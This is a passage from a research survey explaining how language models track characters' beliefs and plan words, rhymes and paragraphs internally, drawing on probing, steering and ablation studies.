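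Two papers from the summer of 2026 replaced questions with games in which a player has to act on an estimate of what somebody else knows or will do. In *Beyond Sally-Anne* by Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), two copies of a model each play a person with a particular job and try to pick the same word from a list of four, without communicating. Two of the words each suit one job, a third loosely suits both, and the fourth is a common word unrelated to either. The sensible choice is the word that suits both jobs when the players know each other's jobs, and the word for one player's job when only that job is known to both. Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated as intended in nearly every game of these two types, while most of the smaller models did so in 20% to 30% of games of the second type.

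When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what its partner knew. The intended choice in this condition was the common, unrelated word. That puzzle is itself hard, because a player who doesn't know the partner's job can hardly tell the partner's word from the unrelated one except by how common it is. Each model also played only ten games per combination of prompt and condition, so the failure is not strong evidence that the model can't represent ignorance.

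Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, compared models with 251 people in two games against computer opponents. In the first, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. The second was Rock, Paper, Scissors against opponents that reasoned to different depths. GPT-5 adjusted to each opponent and did better than people. The researchers collected these results between August and October 2025. None of the tests described here included the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

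The employee game also shows that a model can score better without understanding its opponent better. Three older models earned more when prompted to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. For one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the average payoff rose from 14.2 to 22.4, although its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

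## How language models track beliefs internally

A network that completes "David thinks the wine is in the" with "garage" may have kept a record of what David saw, or it may only have linked his absence with the first place. Both methods give the same answer, so researchers have looked for the difference inside the network, mostly in its attention heads. These are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, and each layer has several. A head computes a vector called a query from the activations at the current token and a vector called a key from those at each earlier token. It copies most from the tokens whose keys best match the query:

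weight of earlier token *s* at token *t* ∝ exp(*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*)

The product *q* · *k* is large when the two vectors point the same way, and *d* is the number of entries in each.

### Reading and steering a character's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small assistant model, stories in which a character either sees a change or misses it. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker then replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story came with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk". The researchers trained probes on every attention head to tell whether the statement was true in the story and whether the character would believe it. Guessing would be right half the time, while probes on the best heads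 were right about the facts 98% of the time and about the character's belief 78% of the time. On most heads, a simple probe could not detect the character's belief.

Zhu and colleagues describe the facts of the story as the model's own belief. This is generous, because the probe detects only what the story states. As *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out, an internal state must do more than carry information to count as a belief.

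The team then changed the activations of 16 heads while the model answered questions. Pushing them in the direction that a probe had used to read the character's belief made almost no difference, which is another case where a probe can find information that does not drive the output. The team also used a probe trained on both labels at once to find a direction towards cases where the character holds a false belief. Pushing the activations in that direction raised accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 66% but lowered accuracy on true beliefs from 95% to 85%.

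The "think" vector had a similar two-sided effect on OLMo 2, so the intervention might simply make out-of-date answers more likely. To help check this, the paper also measures how often a model is right on both versions of a story. A model that gives the same answer whether or not Noor saw the swap can never be right on both. Mistral was right on both versions of 31% of the stories before the intervention and 58% after it, so it must have had some information about what the characters saw, which the facts of the story had been overriding. In a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories with both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

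### Two people, two containers, two drinks

Probes and steering do not explain how a model works out what a character believes. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process step by step using simple stories they wrote. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither can see into the other's container. The prompt includes a question about what Carla believes the cup contains and ends with "Answer:". The right answer is "coffee". If the question is about Carla and the bottle, the right answer is "unknown", because the prompt includes the rule that characters have beliefs only about what they have done or seen.

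The main model was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. According to Prakash and colleagues, it finds the answer in four steps:

1. **Tagging.** The activations at each name, container and drink come to include a tag for its place in the order of mention. Bob, the bottle and beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and coffee are each the second. The tag is separate from the word itself.
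2. **Binding.** The model copies the tags of Carla and the cup to the token "coffee", which now carries "second character, second container" as well as its own tag, "second drink".
3. **Finding the tag.** The question mentions Carla and the cup again. Their tags move to the last token of the prompt, the colon after "Answer", where attention matches them with the same pair of tags at "coffee" and fetches "second drink".
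4. **Finding the word.** The model uses "second drink" to return to the token "coffee" and fetches the word.

The last two steps have the same form, which the paper calls a lookback. It works much like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant tears the ticket in two, pins one half to the coat, gives the other to the owner, and later matches the halves to find the coat. In the network, the coat is the information to be retrieved, called the payload. The half pinned to the coat is the address, and the half the owner carries is the pointer.

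This arrangement suits a system that processes text from left to right. When the model processes "coffee", it has no way to determine whether a question will follow or whom it will be about. Prakash and colleagues suggest that leaving the information in place, under a label, is more useful than preparing answers to every possible question. The same reasoning applies to ordinary text, where a name may matter again three paragraphs later or not at all.

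To test the account, the researchers ran the model on pairs of stories and copied activations from one run into the other. In the most revealing test, the second story kept the question about Carla and the cup but reversed the order of the characters and changed the drinks, so Carla came first and the right answer was "tea". The researchers copied the activations at the final colon of the second story into the first. When they did this after layer 56, the model's answer was "tea" in all 80 pairs. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer was "beer", which is wrong in both stories.

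The account predicts this odd answer because, at that stage, the model's representation of the colon in the second story encodes "first drink" but not yet "tea". The first drink in the first story is beer. Merely associating Carla with a particular drink would not explain the answer "beer".

| Step tested | Activations replaced | Predicted result | Layers where it occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging | Names and containers, with the drinks held fixed | The answer switches to the story's other drink | 20–34 |
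| Binding | Both drinks, taken from a story with the sentences in reverse order | The answer switches to the story's other drink | 33–38 |
| Finding the tag | The final colon | The answer is the drink in the position that was correct in the other story | 34–52 |
| Finding the word | The final colon | The answer is the other story's drink | After 56 |

The result for finding the tag was also consistent across the pairs. For tagging and binding, the paper plots the success rate layer by layer, and the table gives the range in which the model's answers agreed with the prediction. As a control, the researchers also ran the tagging test without holding the drinks fixed. The replacement then changed both halves of the ticket in the same way, so they still matched and the answer generally stayed the same.

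Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern. All of these tests used stories that the model had answered correctly, so they show how it succeeds but don't measure how often it does.

### When one character can see the other

If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know that the cup contains coffee. The model then has to connect Bob with a drink that it has bound to Carla. Prakash and colleagues propose that it makes this connection through a third lookback. In their account, the sentence about who can see whom gets its own tag, the question's tokens get a matching copy, and the model uses the match to retrieve information about Carla.

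They tested this by taking a story in which Bob cannot see Carla and inserting activations from one in which he can. If the inserted activations carry the relevant information, the answer should change from "unknown" to the drink. Replacing only the activations for the sentence about seeing changed the answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing only those for the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Replacing both worked from layer 10 onwards, including the layers between those ranges, where neither replacement worked alone. We would expect this pattern if the model matches information from the two places, because changing only one would create a mismatch.

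It is less certain what this lookback retrieves. The team blocked attention between sentences to see which ones the model depended on. The results suggest that the model retrieves Carla's tag and then uses it to find her drink, but the team could not rule out other possibilities because the story had only two characters.

No one in these stories has a false belief, because no one replaces a drink. Each character either knows what is in a container or has no belief about it. To study false beliefs, Prakash and colleagues used the collection that includes the story of Noor. Changing whether the character saw the event switched the model's answer, at layers similar to those in the drinks stories. They call this evidence preliminary because the stories in that collection do not allow all the same tests. They also found that the model keeps the tags in different directions of its activations for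 the two sets of stories. The model seems to use the same method for both sets, but it apparently does not store all beliefs in one place.

### Keeping a belief apart from the facts

A model that has identified what someone believes must still determine whether a question calls for that belief or for the truth. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system, built on Claude Opus 4.7, that designs and runs experiments on other models. One of its studies used prompts stating that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles, when it was in New Jersey. The model then had to complete a sentence about either where the final is in reality, which the paper calls a "personal belief" question, or where James thinks it is, which the paper calls an "attributed belief" question.

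The system used gradients to estimate how much each parameter affects the model's answers to each kind of question, and added up these estimates within each attention head. It set aside heads that also mattered for plain factual questions and switched off the remaining candidates to see what changed. Most of the detailed results come from Pythia-1B, a base model:

| Heads switched off | Correct about the fact | Correct about James's belief |
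|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 86% |
| One head in layer 4 | 71% | 34% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 21% | 100% |

Switching off random heads changed little, and the model remained almost as good at predicting ordinary text. Wang and colleagues also used a probe to identify which kind of question the model was facing, then amplified the corresponding heads instead of removing them. This raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for a written hint in the prompt. The division is less clear in larger models. In Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B, a single head still had a large effect on reporting beliefs, but sticking to the facts depended on about 25 heads.

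The paper calls its account a "mechanism theory of belief", but a simpler explanation fits most of these numbers. The prompt states James's belief just before asking for it, so the model only has to repeat "Los Angeles". Transformers contain induction heads, which recognise a phrase that has occurred before and copy what followed it. The head in layer 4 may contribute to this copying, while the other three counter it with what the model learned in training. Without those three heads, the model would repeat "Los Angeles" whatever the question was, producing results close to the bottom row of the table.

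Pythia's results on harder stories support this explanation. The Pythia models that Rivière and colleagues tested stayed around chance on false belief passages, where the belief must be inferred. Yet Pythia-1B reports stated beliefs well, and it learned to do so within the first 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. It learned to stick to the facts later and more gradually, and at each stage switching off the relevant heads removed about as much of the ability as the model had gained. The study therefore shows how heads that matter for these questions develop in a network trained only to predict text, but not that the network can infer a belief nobody has stated. Prompts with two people who disagree would be a better test, since copying the only stated belief would no longer be enough.

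Wang and colleagues compare the models' mistakes with two kinds that psychologists study in people: egocentric interference, where what a person knows distorts their judgement of what someone else believes, and altercentric interference, where someone else's belief distorts a person's own judgement of the facts. They base the comparison on how similar the wrong answers are. The study includes no human participants and does not examine whether the same conditions make the errors more or less common in people and in models.

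Commercial assistants make a similar error, but the error alone may reveal little about its cause. In a separate multiple-choice test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always stuck to the facts, but they reported the stated belief correctly only 49%, 55% and 69% of the time. Their own knowledge may have interfered, as it does in people. Post-training may also have taught them to be helpful by correcting false statements, in which case the error would come from that training rather than from a failure to represent what James thinks.

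### Mindreading or bookkeeping

In the drinks stories without a sentence about seeing, answering "What does Carla believe the cup contains?" takes the same search as answering "What did Carla put in the cup?" The mechanism might therefore be a general one for tracking entities, meaning that it records which property goes with which person or thing.

Earlier research makes this likely. Prakash and colleagues build on several studies of entity tracking, including one by Qin Dai and colleagues, who described the order-of-mention tags in 2024. They also mention an experiment in which Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on small symbolic programs. The transformer learned to track which value belonged to which variable, first using shallow shortcuts and later a systematic method. The programs contained no text about what people think, so a network can evidently learn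 this kind of tracking without it.

Researchers can also test how specialised a network's parts are by damaging them. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) ranked the parameters of several models by their influence on theory-of-mind questions and excluded those that mattered most for ordinary text. They replaced the selected parameters, never more than 0.005% of those in a matrix, with an average value. Llama-3-8B's average score fell from 62% to 49%, and its score on false-belief questions about a moved object fell from 48% to 20%. Replacing random parameters had no such effect. These drops are probably somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tried replacing different numbers of parameters and reported the number that did the most damage.

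The same damage also made models worse at repeating a passage word for word, and it lowered most models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to how these models encode word positions. They found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba-1.5-Mini, which handles position differently. Because the parameters are also needed for copying a passage, they are hardly specific to reasoning about other minds. The result still fits well with the lookback account, since anything that disrupts how a model encodes word order should also disrupt tags such as "first" and "second".

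Some of the other checks are consistent with a specialised mechanism but do not establish one. Zhu and colleagues found that their steering left MMLU scores unchanged, and switching off the heads that the Mechanist system identified barely affected the prediction of ordinary text. Neither check requires the model to track who put what where in a story, so a general mechanism for tracking entities could produce both results.

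A test with the same structure but no beliefs involved can separate the two possibilities. For example, a photograph of the garage taken before Marta moved the wine is out of date in the same way as David's belief. Sahin and colleagues used matched prompts to make this kind of comparison in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the models that Prakash and colleagues studied. They found middle-layer heads that track out-of-date representations, but these heads were not specific to beliefs. This is the most direct evidence available, and it favours a general mechanism.

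The lookback for seeing is the best remaining candidate for a mechanism specific to minds, because it uses what a person can observe to change what the model attributes to that person. Prakash and colleagues did not compare it with a story that has no observer, such as one where everything written in Carla's logbook is automatically copied into Bob's, and the model is asked what Bob's logbook lists for the cup. If activations from that story worked in place of those from "Bob can observe Carla's actions", the lookback would be a general way of adding the contents of one record to another. If they did not, the case for a part that handles perception and belief would be much stronger.

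A general mechanism like lookback could still be part of a theory of mind, since people also rely on their memory for names and places to keep track of who knows what. But a theory of mind also needs the principle that people know what they have seen and not what they have missed. In the drinks stories, the prompt states this principle and the model only has to apply it, which it does systematically. The lookback experiments are therefore strong evidence that models don't answer such questions purely from surface associations between words. They are much weaker evidence for what Moore and colleagues call a causal theory of mind, which would also have to cover desires, actions and cases where nobody has stated the rules.

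Tracking who believes what is useful for writing an argument. A model could use a record of these beliefs to distinguish the mayor, who thinks the Mill Street pipes are copper, from the waterworks, which says they are lead, and to direct a reply to the right one. That record would cover people mentioned in the text. Whether models keep a similar record of the user, who may never be named there, is a separate question.

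### Assistants, base models and longer stories

Most of this work examined assistants, so it leaves open how much of the mechanism comes from predicting text. Prakash and colleagues traced lookbacks only in post-trained models, but they also measured how often a wider range of models answered the drinks stories correctly:

| Model | Without a sentence about seeing | With one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 28% | 6% |
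| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 95% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 87% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, post-trained | 96% | 91% |
| OLMo 2 13B, post-trained | 52% | 36% |
| OLMo 2 32B, post-trained | 81% | 68% |

The larger Qwen base model handles the simpler stories well, which suggests that pretraining taught it to bind people, containers and drinks. An earlier study of entity tracking by Prakash and others similarly concluded that fine-tuning enhances mechanisms a model already has. Post-training helped the smaller Qwen model about equally on both kinds of story, but it helped the larger one much more when the story mentioned who can see whom. The base models may lack the lookback for tracking who can see whom, or they may have it but respond poorly to a prompt that opens with a list of instructions. Running the same interventions on the base models, with a few worked examples in place of the instructions,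 would help distinguish these explanations.

The base version of the 13B OLMo model wrongly favoured Marta as the person who had put the wine in the garage. The post-trained version also does poorly on stories that mainly require remembering who did what. Difficulty keeping track of who did what may therefore explain some of its failures on false beliefs, though nobody has traced lookbacks in that model.

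The drinks stories are also very short and come from only four templates. Prakash and colleagues tried a longer version with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three main models could still answer when no one saw anyone else, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct did so with the same lookbacks. Once the story specified who could see whom, none of them was consistently right. These models are from 2024, and later ones may do better. But a long argument can easily involve more than three people with different information.

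## Whether models represent and plan the structure of a text

The Mill Street letter includes a concession that the waterworks already adds orthophosphate. This helps the argument only if a reply follows, such as "but at a dose too low for pipes this old". A model might write the concession because it already has some representation of that reply, or it might do so because letters like this often contain concessions, and generate a reply only afterwards. The finished letter could look the same either way, so researchers have again looked inside networks, starting with how one clause connects to the next.

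### Because, but and so

Linguists have labelled the relations between neighbouring clauses by hand in large collections of text. The Penn Discourse Treebank, for example, contains newspaper articles labelled with relations such as reason, result, contrast and concession. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) looked for the parts of a network that handle 13 of these relations.

Researchers gave a model the start of a sentence and two ways to finish it. After "Bob is hungry, so", the right choice is "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", the right choice is "the canteen is closed". Only the connecting word differs, so a change in the model's preference must come from what the network does with that word.

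The model was GPT-2 medium, a small network from 2019. Miao and Kan first fine-tuned it on similar examples, after which it chose correctly about 80% of the time. They then compared its activations on the two versions. A connection between two parts of the network matters if replacing its signal in the "but" run with its signal from the "so" run moves the model's preference back towards the canteen. Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients. A set of important connections is called a circuit, and its faithfulness is

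faithfulness = preference with the circuit's signals restored ÷ preference of the full model

where the preference is the difference between the model's scores for the two endings. If the full model prefers the "so" ending by 4 points and restoring the circuit's signals produces a preference of 3.6, faithfulness is 90%. That is roughly the average the researchers reached with about 200 connections, which they put at 0.2% of the network. The same number of random connections achieved almost nothing. They also tried a circuit for a different task, working out that Mary gives a beer to John, and it levelled off at about 50%.

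The circuits were less faithful for the causal relations, reason and result, than for other relations, and a circuit that merged the two did at least as well as a specific one for each. For "and" and "in other words", the circuit from the John and Mary task did as well as the specialised circuits or better, so there is no sign that these relations need their own circuits. Circuits found in newspaper text also transferred poorly at first to chat between players of the board game Catan, reaching only 50% after 100 connections. Some failures involved exclamations such as "yay!!!!!" or sentences without a subject, which are rare in newspapers.

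Any two of the 13 circuits had 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections in common, so the network does not have a separate part for each relation. Some of the shared connections also handle negation, synonyms and words such as "might". Connections used only for the discourse task appeared in the middle and upper layers.

This is good evidence that a small network can use a connecting word to decide what kind of clause should follow. Writing the letter is harder, because the writer has to work out how two claims are related before choosing the connecting word, whereas the prompt in this experiment already contained "so" or "but". The sentence "The case would fail if the tests had taken place in April" uses the right connective but gets the logic wrong, and this experiment wouldn't detect that kind of error. Because the network was fine-tuned, the result also doesn't show how much of the skill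 came from ordinary text prediction.

### Planning a word before writing it

A model needs no foresight to handle a relation once the connective has been written. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for foresight. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a word or idea that causes it to write that word or idea later, beyond the next token. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to also cause the model to write a lead-in that suits that word or idea. They call the combination latent planning because the plan never appears in the text.

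The second condition excludes many cases in which a model only anticipates a later word. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called. The representation of Austin need not affect that word, so this is probably not planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

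In their main example the lead-in does depend on the goal. The model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that the model has not yet written. An ideal predictor would calculate

*p*("an") = Σ *p*(noun)

where the sum runs over the nouns that take "an". In the researchers' set of professions, 22 of 108 do. A predictor that knew only this proportion would give "an" a probability of 0.20, for a loss of 1.59. One that had already settled on "accountant" with 80% confidence would have a loss of 0.22. So the training objective rewards looking ahead here, and it does so at the very next token.

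Hanna and Ameisen tested models from the Qwen-3 family. The two smallest, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". Accuracy on "an" rose through the 4B and 8B models but passed 80% only at 14B. The researchers studied the larger models with transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features that each ideally respond to a single concept. At the word "is", features for "accountant" were active in the 14B model and fed other features that promoted "an". Switching off the planning features made "an" less likely where models had been right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely where models had been wrong, even in the 4B and 8B models, which suggests that those two have a weaker version of the same mechanism.

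Hanna and Ameisen use a second task to test whether the model plans ahead or just treats a phrase like "an accountant" as one long word. The number of dogs falls from five to one, and the model has to continue "Now there". It must choose "is" before it writes "1", and "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be stored as a single unit. Small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", so they had computed the number but not used it in time to choose the verb. The 8B and 14B models chose "is" correctly every time. In Spanish, where the noun's gender decides between "el" and "la", no model got "la" right more than about 60% of the time.

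Models therefore seem to learn planning one case at a time. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn because each kind of goal needs its own lead-in, so a network learns it only after simpler ways of reducing the loss. During training, the model also doesn't have to continue from its own bad choices. If it fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, as it supplied the next step in the path-finding puzzles. Training models on their own complete outputs, as in reinforcement learning, may encourage planning more.

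### Rhyming couplets

Writing "an accountant" involves looking ahead by one word. Rhyme tests planning over a longer span, because the last word of a line has to rhyme with the line before, and the words leading up to it have to make sense. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". This changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, so the example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

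Lindsey and colleagues found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Outsiders cannot repeat the work because the model is closed, so four other teams looked for similar features in open models.

| Study | Models | Does changing early rhyme information change the rhyme? | Do the words before it adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, at the line break | Yes |
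| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | In the 8B and 14B models, about 40% of the time | They change, but without clearly favouring the new rhyme |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Yes, mainly at the rhyme word | Yes, more in larger and post-trained models |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | At the line break, only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | No | No |

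Hanna and Ameisen found that when Qwen-3 models start the second line of a rhyming couplet, they represent little about how it will end. Instead, they mostly retrieve the rhyme sound from the first line just before the rhyme is due, when features that detect an approaching line ending direct attention back to that line.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion. They built steering vectors from lines ending in two different sounds, using the same method as Kouwenhoven and colleagues' "think" vector, and added each one at a single token near the end of the first line. One couplet began, "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick". Gemma 2 9B normally continued, "And stood for years, enduring every trick". When steered towards words like "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" after "enduring". To check whether the lead-in prepared the rhyme,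 the researchers deleted the first line and the final word and had the model finish the second line again. In every model, the original rhyme came back more often than chance would predict. The effect also appeared in base models, so next-word prediction can produce some planning by itself, though post-training strengthened the effect.

The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In the brick example, the model adapts only the last few words, and the two attention heads that carry most of the rhyme information in Gemma 2 9B usually affect the output towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen also found signs of such local planning in their larger models. When they activated features that promote a particular word while a model continued a children's story, the larger models often built a suitable phrase around the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream".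 But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the results depended on how strongly they were activated. Their stricter test of couplets may also have missed weak planning, because it compared old and new lead-ins while the steering was still on, so the model could get the new rhyme from the steering with either lead-in.

Where a model keeps the rhyme also matters. A steering vector at the word "brick" may only make the model misread the word it has to rhyme with. A vector that works at the line break is better evidence of a plan, because the model would have to have copied the rhyme there for later use. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the two places. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well. When the researchers replaced the activations there, at every layer, with those from a line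 with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 67% of the time, but none of the other 13 models did so more than 7% of the time. Most of the other models switched when the researchers replaced the activations at the rhyme word itself.

The information at the line break was therefore present in several models but made a difference in only one. Ma and Rui traced most of its effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads. Size alone does not explain the exception, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger and relied on the rhyme word instead. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap between 67% and 7% is too large to result from the small sample.

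A model may also plan in one kind of text and improvise in another. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which finished with "a crunchy habit". They found no feature that both represented "habit" early and shaped the words before it. Cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab") seem to have combined only at the last word. Yet the same model planned in some programming tasks. When it had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, it wrote a comma because it was about to specify that item with a "1". Suppressing the feature for the "1" made it close the bracket instead, and the program failed. The base version also planned, though less effectively, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning refines existing planning.

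### What a paragraph break contains

An argument develops over paragraphs, so methods that look for a single planned word do not suit it. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to read the whole next paragraph from a model's activations at the blank line before it. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used two methods. The first inserted the activations into a fresh copy of the model with an empty prompt and let it generate text. The second trained a linear map from the activations to a separate system's representation of text passages, then decoded that representation into words.

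The researchers scored the results by their similarity in meaning to the paragraph the model actually wrote:

| Source of the text | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| Empty prompt plus the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Activations mapped to a passage code | 0.55 |
| Rewritten with all the earlier text available | 0.82 |

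The activations at the break are therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. Five tokens can be enough to reveal a topic, and the methods mostly recovered topic. With the linear map, 76% of the reconstructed paragraphs were at least in a related field. Only 3% shared supporting facts with the real paragraph, compared with 15% for the copying method and 79% for paragraphs rewritten with the earlier text available. For the Mill Street letter, this would be like learning that the next paragraph is about water treatment, but not whether it concedes a point or answers one.

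Outlines of whole documents gave weaker results. The researchers applied the linear map at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared the output with an outline of the finished text. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal detail. The prompts typically gave a title and a list of topics, so some of the match in subject may come from the prompt rather than from planning.

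Pochinkov and colleagues also examined when the next topic appears in the model's activations. They had Gemma-2-9B write pairs of paragraphs on different topics, such as blockchain and then ancient Mayan architecture, and copied activations from the tokens around the break. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity to the second topic was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The model seems to turn to the next topic only when it has finished the current one. A writer who ended a paragraph with a sentence that prepared for the next would need to know the next topic sooner. The method might still miss some plans, such as one spread over many tokens, because the researchers copied from one token at a time.

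Stories allow a test over longer distances. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, had four open models write 2,000 stories, and another model marked about 12 main events in each. Each event was classified by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Probes on the activations at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than guesses based on how often each type occurred overall.

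This apparent long-range planning may only reflect how predictable the story is from the existing text. If two characters have quarrelled, for example, any reader can expect a further change in their relationship. The researchers added a control for this that most such studies lack. They trained similar classifiers on a numerical summary of the story so far, made by a separate model with no access to the writer's activations. The probes clearly beat these text-only classifiers on the next event, but not on any later event. For later events, the study therefore gives no evidence of a plan beyond what the text already makes likely. Stronger text-only classifiers might narrow even the advantage on the next event.

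### From reading a plan to changing it

Pochinkov and colleagues count a model as planning if information about later text can be decoded from it, but they acknowledge that they have not settled how much this information affects the model's behavior. Hanna and Ameisen object that the definition is too broad. If a model always continues a list with 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe can predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the model can add 2 each time without a plan.

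In a more realistic test, models read the first sentence of a children's story and then added a sentence that introduced an animal. In Llama-3-8B and two of the Qwen-3 models, a probe at the end of the prompt could predict fairly well which of four common animals would appear. The researchers then replaced all the activations at that position with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Fewer than 10% of the new sentences contained the replacement animal, and most still contained the original one. The models were presumably choosing the animal later, or from information elsewhere in the prompt.

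One continuation introduced "a small, curious fox". Many animals are small and curious, so the words before "fox" did not prepare for that animal in particular. Even if the replacement had changed the animal every time, this example would show forward planning without backward planning.

Jung and colleagues pushed the activations of the model OLMo-3.1-32B in a direction that predicted events between characters. At the second-highest strength, this raised the share of such events by 17 percentage points, and pushing the other way lowered it by 24. In a smaller trial, the same method gave no such control over Gemma, although the probes worked at least as well there. In both models, they applied the push throughout each story. OLMo's result therefore shows that the direction can influence what a story contains, but not that an unaltered model uses it to decide on an event before writing it.

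### Coherence without a hidden plan

These experiments best fit the forecast that models plan over short stretches and in familiar forms. They give little support to the view that a model must hold a plan of a long argument to write one. Finished essays are often coherent, so their coherence must come partly from something other than a plan of the whole argument.

One source of structure is rereading, as when most of the open models looked back at the earlier text to find the rhyme. Suppose an essay announces, "There are two objections." A person who writes this usually has both in mind. A model could write the sentence because such sentences are common, then look back after the first objection, detect that the second is missing and produce one. Rereading can't explain a model that chooses to concede one point rather than another because it already has a good answer.

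A model may also rely on familiar essay templates. Many argumentative essays state a claim, give reasons, raise an objection, answer it and conclude. A model that has learned this order can predict that a reply will follow an objection without representing the reply's content. Its activations might then carry information about the kind of passage to come, much as they did for events in stories. None of the planning experiments separates a learned template from a plan for a particular argument. Testing models on essays with an unusual order, such as one that withholds its claim until after two concessions, would help separate the two.

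A model can also write its plan down. Maar and colleagues call planning implicit when the plan exists only in the activations and explicit when it is part of the output. Reasoning models write notes before they answer. In these notes they can outline an essay and choose a concession together with its reply, then reread both while writing the essay. This would be real planning of an argument, but it would need little implicit planning. It would also be weak evidence about what next-word prediction can produce, since post-training teaches models how to use such notes.

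However, the notes do not always guide the result. Maar and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, in which models that had been nudged towards a wrong answer often wrote reasoning that justified it. They interpret this as implicit planning, in which the model settles on the answer first and then chooses steps that lead to it. This is closer to planning an argument than planning a rhyme is. But if the nudge puts the answer in the prompt, the model can reread it there and need not hold it as a hidden goal. To test whether the notes guide an essay, researchers could edit the outline in them, for instance by swapping one reply for another, and see whether the essay follows the edited version.

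None of these studies traces how the claims in a full argument support one another in a large model. The discourse circuits link two clauses in GPT-2 medium, and the planning experiments concern a word, a rhyme, a topic or a type of event. The open models tested have at most 70 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with model size, so the strongest models of late 2026 may plan further ahead. However, outsiders cannot examine those models' activations.

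Such a study could use the Mill Street letter. To test whether a model tracks how strongly the evidence supports the claim, researchers could change "40 of the street's 60 houses" to "2 of the street's 60 houses" and ask the model for a closing sentence that restates the claim. If the model tracks this support, it should replace "almost certainly" with something weaker. It should do the same when it processes the original letter with only its activations for the test results replaced by those from the altered version.

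To test for planning, researchers could stop the model just before it writes the concession, look for a representation of the upcoming reply (that the dose is too low), and replace it with the representation of a different reply, perhaps that passing lorries crack the protective coating. If the model plans forward, the later reply should change. If it plans backward from the reply, the concession should change too. For example, it might grant that the coating has held so far, instead of mentioning only that the waterworks adds the chemical.

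## How model-written arguments differ from human ones

Outsiders can read the arguments that the strongest models write, even though they cannot examine those models' activations. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five leading models on the same questions. The human essays came from two American publications that asked several writers to respond to one question. Room for Debate, a *New York Times* series that ended in 2018, supplied 1,039 essays from 195 debates, with a median length of 352 words. The magazine *Boston Review* supplied 448 replies from 61 forums, with a median of 1,150 words.

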